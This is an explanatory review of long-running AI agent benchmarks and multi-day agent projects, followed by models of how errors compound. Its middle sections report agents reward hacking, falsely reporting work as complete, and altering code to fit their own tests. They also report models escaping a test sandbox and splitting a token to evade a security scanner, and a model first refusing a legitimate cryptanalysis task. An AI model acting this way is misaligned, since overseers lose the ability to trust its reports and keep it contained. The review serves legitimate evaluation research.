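Most software projects don't start with a finished program to imitate. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes some projects that are closer to ordinary work. Its 20 projects include rewriting existing software (such as porting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, from Go to Rust), building working equivalents of products like Slack and Excel, training small models and speeding up numerical code. Experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per project. Agents get 2 to 10 hours and aren't told the limit.

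Most projects come with visible checks for the agent to use while it works and stricter hidden ones for the final score. The Slack project, for example, has 129 tests of its programming interface, 11 of its connection to an older chat protocol and three in which part of the system crashes. Another AI agent then uses the finished product through its graphical interface and scores it. The project's score is the lower of the automatic score and this agent's score, so a working server with a broken graphical interface doesn't pass.

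Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. Each combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are now several months behind the best models.

The runs used 27.2 million tokens on average, but the median was 7.6 million, so a few huge runs account for much of the average. The largest used 877 million. Token use also varied greatly with the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in Codex.

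Runs that used more tokens weren't more successful. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each project by token use, so that hard projects wouldn't distort the comparison. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. This suggests that many of the largest runs were by agents that had got stuck. It doesn't mean that a larger budget is harmful, since an agent that finds a good approach quickly will also finish sooner.

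The records of their actions support this. In one run with Terminus 2, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Runs with Claude Code succeeded 41.9% of the time when they had the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% of the time when they had the most.

### What happens when agents build on their own code?

Even a program that passes its tests may be hard to change later. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests this with 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a substantial request with a time limit of two to four hours, and every step after the first starts from the code the agent left behind. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5.

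Hidden tests check each step, and most also check that earlier features still work. An agent completes a project only if it passes every step. Nine models, most of them released this autumn, attempted each project four times.

| Model | Projects completed (% of runs) | Completed at least once in four runs (%) | Steps passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5 | 31.9 | 56.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 49.1 |
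| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1 | 27.5 | 40.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1 | 21.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9 | 15.9 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5 | 15.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0 | 8.7 | 24.4 |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9 | 5.8 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 13.9 |

The order of the top few models could easily change because the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 11.6% to 25.7%. Of the 69 projects, 38 were not completed by any model in any run.

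Models succeed less often as a project goes on. Zeng and colleagues divided each project into fifths and measured the share of runs that had passed every step so far. For Opus 5.5, this share fell from 54.7% in the first fifth to 19.2% in the last. This share can only go down, so some decline is inevitable. But the share of individual steps passed, which could have stayed level, also fell, from 40.7% to 27.8% across all models.

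For every model, the largest drop in runs still on track came between the first and second fifths, and many runs had already failed by then. One reason for these early failures is that the first step can be very large. For the PHP interpreter, the reference solution to the first step alone is about 37,000 lines of C.

Whether an agent passes a step also depends heavily on whether it passed the one before. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. The obvious explanation is that a fault the agent leaves in its code can make every later step fail if later tests check the same feature.

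That is probably part of the explanation, but the two figures can't show how large a part, because they combine all nine models and all 69 projects. A step that follows a failure is more likely to come from a weak model or a hard project, so there would be a gap even if the steps had no effect on each other.

The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that such differences matter a lot. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, the model would complete about 6% of five-step projects and 1% of eight-step projects, the median length. It actually completed 18.5% of all projects. Its successful steps must have clustered in certain runs, either because some projects were easier or because good early code helped with later steps.

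Separating these causes would require giving the agent a correct version of the earlier steps and measuring how often it then passes the next one. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment for future work. Their results show that agents struggle to keep extending their own programs, but not how much of the difficulty comes from their earlier code.

### Ways in which the projects fail

Missed edge cases are the easiest failures to recognise, because the program mostly works. The gotree versions that failed one test out of 2,001 are an extreme example. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed every visible test but sized certain floating elements incorrectly. Only two visible tests covered the layout of such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

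Writing more tests doesn't necessarily prevent this, since an agent that has misread the specification will write tests with the same misreading. In a test for an email server, Qwen 3.8 Max put two arguments in the wrong order and then changed the server to match the test, although it had been given a document showing the correct order. In successful runs, models more often checked their work against something independent. On a project about encrypted connections, Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance test program and fixed the faults it found, while Gemini 4 Argon tested against only one other implementation and failed.

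There is less direct evidence of poor early architecture. The best available evidence may be the 20 projects in which agents build a system and then update it to meet later versions of its specification. Across all models, 2.9% of these runs succeeded, compared with 15.0% of runs in which agents had to make existing libraries faster without changing their output.

An early design decision could cause trouble here. Lua had a single number type until version 5.3 added a separate integer type, which changes the results of some calculations. If the agent builds its interpreter around a single number type, it has to revise code in many places to add the second. But these projects also begin with writing a whole system from scratch, which alone could explain much of the difference.

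Inherited mistakes are easier to identify in individual runs. In one project, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program print "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous step did the same. It then stopped with more than three hours left.

Stopping too soon was very common in Multi-step SWE. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time available. Zeng and colleagues also examined a sample of the agents' final reports:

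| What the agent reported at the end of a failed step | Share |
|---|---|
| The step was complete, with no known problem | 52% |
| Specific tests were failing or features were missing | 26% |
| Time was the reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The agents in the second row are more puzzling, since they knew what was wrong and had a median of 66 minutes left to work on it. The first row matters more to anyone who relies on agents' reports, because when an agent reported success without reservation, the step had still failed 57% of the time, not much below the 65% failure rate for all steps. Opus 5.5 was more reliable, but 26% of its unreserved reports of success were wrong.

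Desai and colleagues put only 7.6% of the failures they classified under premature termination, which seems to contradict this. The difference probably comes from how they categorize failures. If an agent submits faulty code with hours to spare because it thinks the work is finished, Desai and colleagues can count that as an implementation failure, their largest category at 41.6%. They also found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of 526 failures, but that figure is less informative than it looks because better tests would have exposed almost any faulty program.

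Some agents tried to cheat on the tests. Desai and colleagues had a language model review all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs for reward hacking. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as probing the scoring program or opening a file with the solution. In 10.2% of runs (132), it submitted work that contained a deliberate way around the tests. None of these submissions received credit. The true rate of cheating may be higher, since the review could only find cheating that left traces.

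The rate varied greatly by model. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7, or one run in 200. The harness may matter as well. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Terminus 2 (24 of 42), but only 24% of its failures in Codex.

Clark describes two incidents at OpenAI that went further. During a test of hacking skills, models with weakened safeguards broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and took the answers from a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other incident, a model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the scoring server when a security scanner blocked a login token in its code. The model split the token in two so the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

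OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to persistence, because a model that keeps trying is more likely to find a weakness. This is a good reason to keep the answers and the scoring program entirely out of the agent's reach, as MirrorCode does. When Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat on MirrorCode, none succeeded with the current harness.

Timeouts made up 31.4% of the classified failures in SWE-Marathon. That isn't surprising, since agents get at most 10 hours for projects that would take an expert at least 40. Some agents also wasted time. In the Terminus 2 harness, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call from the same run. This harness produced 63 of the 83 timeouts that Desai and colleagues examined more closely, though it was used in only about half of the combinations they tested.

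A larger budget would presumably help agents that were still making progress when time ran out, but it would make no difference to those that were repeating the same call or had already declared their work finished.

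## What have models done in runs lasting days?

In 2026, teams of agents wrote a C compiler and a web browser, moved a large program to another programming language, weakened a proposed cryptographic standard and solved a famous problem in mathematics. Each project took between two and a half days and two weeks. The projects were more ambitious than most benchmark tasks, but the companies involved chose them, people helped to varying degrees, and in most of them no single agent had to work for anywhere near the full time.

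### Software projects

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can carry out. In two weeks, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust. Their compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processor. It also compiled other large programs, such as SQLite, and passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites.

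No agent managed the others. Each one claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, did the work and merged its changes. The harness then started a new session. Carlini put most of the effort into tests. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this.

With hundreds of independent tests, each agent could work on a different failure, but compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini divided the task with a new test program, which compiled most of the kernel with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault had to be in that selection. This let the agents look for different bugs at the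 same time.

The compiler still has serious limitations. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage takes up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Even with every optimisation turned on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults but had limited success, because changes kept breaking other features. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

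A few weeks earlier, Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had used agents to build a web browser. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. (In the title of an interview with Lin, Willison puts the number of parallel agents in the thousands.)

Cursor's first design let agents coordinate as equals through a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents worked about as fast as two or three. Replacing the locks helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the design that worked, planners created tasks and workers carried them out. After each cycle, a judge model decided whether to continue. The next cycle started fresh, which Lin says is still necessary because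 agents drift.

The browser worked, with visible faults. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces a post in which Willison notes a garbled tab name and, on Google's homepage, unstyled buttons and a huge misplaced plus icon. The page otherwise looked mostly correct. Willison had expected somebody to build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and considers the existing tests of whether a browser follows web standards the "cheat code" for such a project. A browser that displays a page mostly correctly is still far from being fast and secure enough for daily use.

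The port of Bun did produce software that people use every day. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig, Bun's original language, into Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions in a guide for the other agents. Sumner then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two more reviewed the translation for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them.

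About two minutes into the first full attempt, agents started running commands that hid or discarded one another's work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, agents put empty placeholders in place of functions that caused errors. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Up to 64 agents worked at once, but one engineer spent most of the 11 days watching them and revising their instructions.

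The agents had two very good ways to check their work, the Rust compiler and Bun's test suite. At one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents. The test suite had more than a million checks and was written in TypeScript, so it worked on both the old and new versions. Two days after the first run of the full suite, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every platform.

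Even this suite missed 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the port but not after it. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a function call sat inside a check that Rust removes from released versions, so the feature worked for developers but failed for some users. Another mistake lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which real projects exceeded. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Claude Code has used the new version since June. Willison checked an installed copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet out.

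### Cryptography and mathematics

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a small team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. The one researcher involved wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was sound.

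For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduces the expected work from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on larger versions remain impractical. Anyone can check the result by running the published code, which recovers a key in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, acknowledges the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography researcher's assessment, points out that the attack applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before but contains no fundamentally new mathematics.

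Anthropic's second result was much harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and researchers often study weaker versions of it. Claude at first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After some prodding, it worked for about a week, wrote a billion tokens and found an attack on a weakened version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. The attack would still take about $2^{89}$ operations, so nobody can test it by running it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

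The largest of these projects concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

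OpenAI's researchers made several important decisions during the project, so it isn't good evidence that agents could have kept such a large effort on course by themselves. The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

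The agents also built on substantial earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that reaches unlimited speed. The missing step was to do this while keeping the outside force smooth.

Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from that work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the pair's work did help, the agents may have had less to discover for themselves, but that has no bearing on whether the proof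 is correct.

Anthropic's agents have also formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but formalising a proof means writing out every step for a proof checker, which is an enormous job. In September, dozens of agents finished the first complete formalisation. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 did it again, using general tools and a shared database. The second attempt took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for the first, according to *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

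Fable 5.2 also wrote an operating system in eight days, which 凤凰网 describes as the model's independent work. An operating system is harder to judge than a formal proof, because a system that starts up and runs a few programs could still lose data under heavy use.

### How long does each agent work?

| Project | Time | Agents | Tokens or cost | What people did | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
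| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | About $20,000 | Wrote tests and improved the harness | Test suites, GCC |
| Browser | About a week | Hundreds | Trillions of tokens | Designed the roles and prompts | A judge agent |
| Bun port | 11 days | Up to 64 | About $165,000 | Planned, watched and revised instructions | Rust compiler, test suite |
| HAWK attack | 60 hours | Several | About $100,000 | Gave occasional guidance | Running the attack |
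| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | About 10,000 | Millions of dollars | Chose problems, moved agents, pooled ideas | Lean |
| Fermat, second formalisation | 30 hours | 1,000 | – | Built the tools and the database | Proof checker |

The times in the table are for whole projects, so they are weak evidence of how long any one agent can work. Sixteen agents could work at most 5,376 hours in two weeks. Carlini counted nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session on the compiler can't have lasted much more than 2.7 hours. Agents started each session with an empty context and had to learn about the project from its files.

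The Bun port also divided well into smaller tasks. Sumner estimates it would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours if each works 2,000 hours a year. Spread over 1,448 files, that is about four hours per file, well within METR's 27-hour horizon for the best current models. The calculation is crude because some of the work involved many files at once. Still, it shows how a project can be hundreds of times longer than a model's time horizon without requiring any agent to exceed it.

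The second attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem had the more impressive result, but it is weaker evidence of endurance. No agent in it can have worked for more than 30 hours, whereas an agent in the first attempt could have worked for up to 11 days. The second attempt probably took no less total work, since 1,000 agents working for 30 hours makes 30,000 agent-hours, while 50 agents working for 11 days makes about 13,000.

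The Navier–Stokes run is harder to classify because OpenAI's totals are consistent with two explanations. If 10,000 agents shared the 130 billion tokens equally, each wrote 13 million, or about 41 per second for 88 hours. That is a plausible speed for a model writing almost without pause, so each agent may have worked the whole time, with its history compacted repeatedly. Alternatively, the harness may have regularly replaced agents with new ones that continued from the old ones' messages and results.

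The distinction matters because some work is hard to divide. Large software projects may be mostly collections of shorter tasks, but Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* suggests that a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year may be doing a single year-long task. Navier–Stokes looks more like the mathematician's task than Bun does, so it would be useful to know whether any of its agents followed a single line of thought for days. The 19-day MirrorCode run is better evidence about one agent, although it probably ended with a program that failed at least one test.

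### What can a demonstration prove?

A successful demonstration shows that a result is possible with a particular model, harness, budget and amount of human help, but not how often the same combination would fail. If a company tries 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of success, it has an 88% chance of at least one success to announce. A reader who hears only about that success could easily conclude that the method is reliable.

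The companies have an interest in which projects the public hears about. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the models behind four of the six projects in the table, and Cursor sells programming agents. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is meant to attract customers, mentions the Fermat formalisation alongside three working electronic devices and two solved problems about black holes. 凤凰网 reports that some people see such feats as an attempt to raise expectations of the company's value.

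The published accounts include some failures. Carlini has given the compiler project to every generation of Claude 4 models. The earliest could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. OpenAI started on all the open Millennium Prize problems (six, by Quanta Magazine's count) and a few others. It spent more than half of the 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI took agents off those problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so one success out of six shouldn't be read as a success rate.

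These projects are also unrepresentative because they had good ways to check the results. All except the browser had an external checker that could reject wrong work, and browsers have detailed public standards. Most jobs have nothing comparable. A team redesigning a confusing website, for example, can't run a million tests to find out whether it has succeeded.

The best reply to these doubts is that several of the results were unprecedented. Even if many failures went unreported, selective reporting can't account for a valid proof about Navier–Stokes that nobody had found in roughly 90 years. It also doesn't easily explain why newer models do better when Carlini gives them the same project again.

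The missing failure rate matters more for some uses than for others. In mathematics, a model that fails 999 times in 1,000 can still be very valuable, because a proof checker discards the failures and one valid proof is enough. But a company moving its payroll to a new system has only one attempt that counts, and may not notice for months that some figures are wrong.

Anyone can inspect many of these results, but some take much more effort to check than others. Checking the HAWK attack takes a few hours of computing. Lean checks proofs automatically, but people must still confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. Few people will ever read more than a small part of a browser with a million lines of code. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, worries that developers will see the tests pass and deploy software that nobody has personally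 verified.

Repeating a project would answer some of these questions. Running the compiler project 20 more times at the original price would cost about $400,000, far less than OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. If the tests and instructions stayed the same each time, researchers could measure the failure rate.

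## Why do small errors add up over many steps?

The simplest model of a long task treats it as a chain of $n$ steps that all have to go right. It assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that no error can be undone. The chance of finishing is then $p^n$. To find the length $n_s$ at which this falls to some level $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms:

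$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing 693. If the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time, the first agent can handle only tasks that take a single step.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made a similar argument on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score, but lets the model complete tasks ten times longer. Under this formula, for a time horizon to double every 3.6 months, the error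 rate per step only has to halve in the same period.

Agents can also repair some of their errors. If an agent makes an error on a share $e$ of steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors before they do damage, its failure rate per step drops from $e$ to $e(1-r)$. With $e$ = 1% and $r$ = 90%, the failure rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success again rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing 99% of errors would raise it to about 6,900.

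This assumes that the agent never changes a correct step into a wrong one. If it does so for a share $f$ of its correct steps, the failure rate is $e(1-r) + (1-e)f$. With $f$ at 1%, the agent above would manage 63 steps, slightly fewer than if it had never checked its work.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. The agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It succeeds at 25% of tasks twice that long.

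This model predicts that the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Using METR's data, Ord found a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and considered this close enough given the noise in the data.

Later estimates also fall below the prediction, including some from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which refits METR's data with different task weights.

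| Estimate | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Half-life model | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 and 59 minutes) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, METR's first estimate (25 and 137 minutes) | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, Zhao's fit | 0.29 |
| o3, Zhao's fit | 0.27 |
| Nine of the ten strongest models on METR's January collection, Zhao's fit | 0.25 or less |

The two figures for GPT-5 show how much the ratio depends on the fitting. METR also takes both horizons from a logistic curve, which can't match an exponential exactly, but this mismatch doesn't explain the low ratios. A logistic curve with the same slope as the exponential at the 50% point would give a ratio of 0.37.

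A low ratio means that the success rate falls earlier than the half-life model predicts, but also more slowly. The slower decline makes an enormous difference on very long tasks. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the logistic curve applied to gotree earlier gave a 29% chance of completing an 80-hour job and a 7% chance of completing a 680-hour one. A constant half-life would give 13% and about one in 38 million.

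One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. According to Zhao, Ord came round to this view in 2026 and now thinks agents probably don't have a half-life. Another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to the original essay, is that some tasks may be harder per minute than others.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 72 minutes and its 80% horizon is 18.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.26. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer because the long tasks that succeed are mostly from the easier half.

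Zhao proves that a logistic curve with any ratio of 0.25 or less could come from such a mixture of constant failure rates. The same curve could also come from tasks whose failure rate rises over time. So the ratio rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't show whether an agent gets more or less reliable as it works.

The same problem affects the comparison with people. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant half-life, the 12-hour figure would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip, since 12 hours is eight half-lives.) The slower decline may mean that people are better than agents at fixing earlier mistakes, but METR's curve also combines people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

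Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds. Zhao finds that both runs succeed more often than this for nine of the ten strongest models on the January collection, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. However, the difference isn't statistically clear for any of the ten models when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times.

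It also depends on the first hour of a long task being no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48. For another open model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the chain was extended to 96.

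Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and had it start a new task from there, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. The results are evidence against the idea that a step has one fixed probability $p$, because being part of a longer task can make the same step harder, but these are small models on an artificial problem.

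### What happens when the model already has a plan?

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second kind of failure with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

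Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making it through 15 turns without a mistake. Constant accuracy of 99% would have taken it to 69. Accuracy must therefore have fallen along the way, and when Sinha and colleagues measured each turn separately, they found that it had. (They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.)

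The longer history might have made the task harder regardless of what it contained, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. To test these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes mattered. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. It fell further as they put more errors into the history. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

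Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but errors in the history still made them perform worse.

Thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, solved the second problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training these models to get tasks right, rather than only to continue text, may help. It may also help that the harness removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so each new calculation starts without it. A test on models that don't think gives some support to the second reason, since they also did better when shown only the most recent turns. This works only because the task never requires anything older than the last total.

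Asking models to check their earlier answers was much less successful. It helped some models at first, but the checks used up the context window, and the thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Thinking also let models do far more steps in one go. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the simple model applied, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

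Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that steps are independent, because one mistake makes others more likely. It's less clear how much this matters for ordinary agents. Sinha and colleagues examined labelled failures on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, mostly because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. That judgement is subjective, and an agent may also repeat a search because it has no better idea, rather than because it is copying its own errors.

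### A million steps without an error

If a history full of mistakes causes more mistakes, one solution is to show the model no history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't think before it answers, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got every one right.

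MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains only a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model answers with the next move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from that position. Because each call gets only this information, moves remain about equally easy even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

That still leaves a million chances to fail. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance of finishing would be effectively zero, so MAKER puts every move to a vote. It keeps asking the same question until one answer has three more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of $k$ votes picks the right answer with probability

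$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With one error in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting through all the moves, while a lead of three gives 99.9%. With a lead of three, the vote repairs all but about one in a million errors before the next move builds on them.

Voting only works this well if the errors are independent. To help keep them independent, MAKER discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both tend to be signs that the model is confused. Once answers went past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten. Even so, some moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

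The run took at least 3.1 million model calls, three for each move. Few moves needed more than three, so these calls made up nearly all of the cost. To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole run in advance, and calculated that GPT-4.1 mini would be thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models they considered.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs just over ten times as much. But this depends on giving each call only a small part of the task. At 99% accuracy per move, giving each call 1,000 moves would, by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive, because very few of the long answers would be entirely correct.

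MAKER shows that a high error rate per call doesn't put a fixed limit on the length of a task. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the Tower of Hanoi has a known strategy, a state that fits in a few lines, and correct answers that are always identical. A harness for programming would need some other way to decide which answers agree, since two correct versions of a program are rarely identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question which important problems can be divided this finely.

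### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting makes errors more likely if the model is wrong more than half the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes lowers that to less than 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) presents a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers have to swap sides along a row of $2n+1$ cells, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. As in MAKER, the model received the strategy and made each move in a separate call. It almost never failed on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more often than right. These were typically counting mistakes. For example, GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue checker to a long row of them.

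A single hard move of this kind ruins the whole attempt, because each call sees only the current position and has no way to discover that an earlier call got it wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their results for GPT-5.2 show how little the length of the task matters by comparison:

| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
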